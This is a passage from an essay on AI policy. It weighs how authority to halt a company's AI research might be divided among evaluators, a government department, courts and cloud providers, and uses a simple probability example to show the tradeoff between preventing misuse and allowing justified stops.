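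Leaving companies alone can also concentrate power. Fist and colleagues worry that a leading company could automate its research and keep much better models for itself than it offers to the public. Lehane reasonably argues that public rules would reduce the concentration of power, because the companies now largely set their own. But OpenAI also wants federal law to override state laws on the same risks, which would remove California as an independent overseer before anyone knew whether the federal system worked.

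Dividing the power would make it harder to misuse. An outside evaluator could examine the research but not stop it. A government department could order a temporary stop but would have to publish its reasons, and a court could decide whether to extend the stop. Cloud companies would carry out the order with no say in it.

Dividing power also makes justified action less likely. Suppose each of three bodies would agree to a justified stop 90% of the time and to an unjustified one 20% of the time. If they decide independently and all three must agree, then

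$$0.9^3\approx 73\%\ \text{of justified stops go ahead},\qquad 0.2^3=0.8\%\ \text{of unjustified ones}$$

A single body would allow 90% of the justified stops but also 20% of the unjustified ones. Three bodies whose leaders all owed their jobs to the same president would probably not decide independently, so they would offer less protection than three independent bodies.

The number of decision-makers should depend on what the power allows. An unnecessary request for information does little damage, so one agency could make such requests alone. An order to stop a company's research can cost billions of dollars and destroy the company's lead, so more than one decision-maker should have to approve it. In an emergency, one official could order a stop that ends automatically after a few days unless the others agree to extend it.
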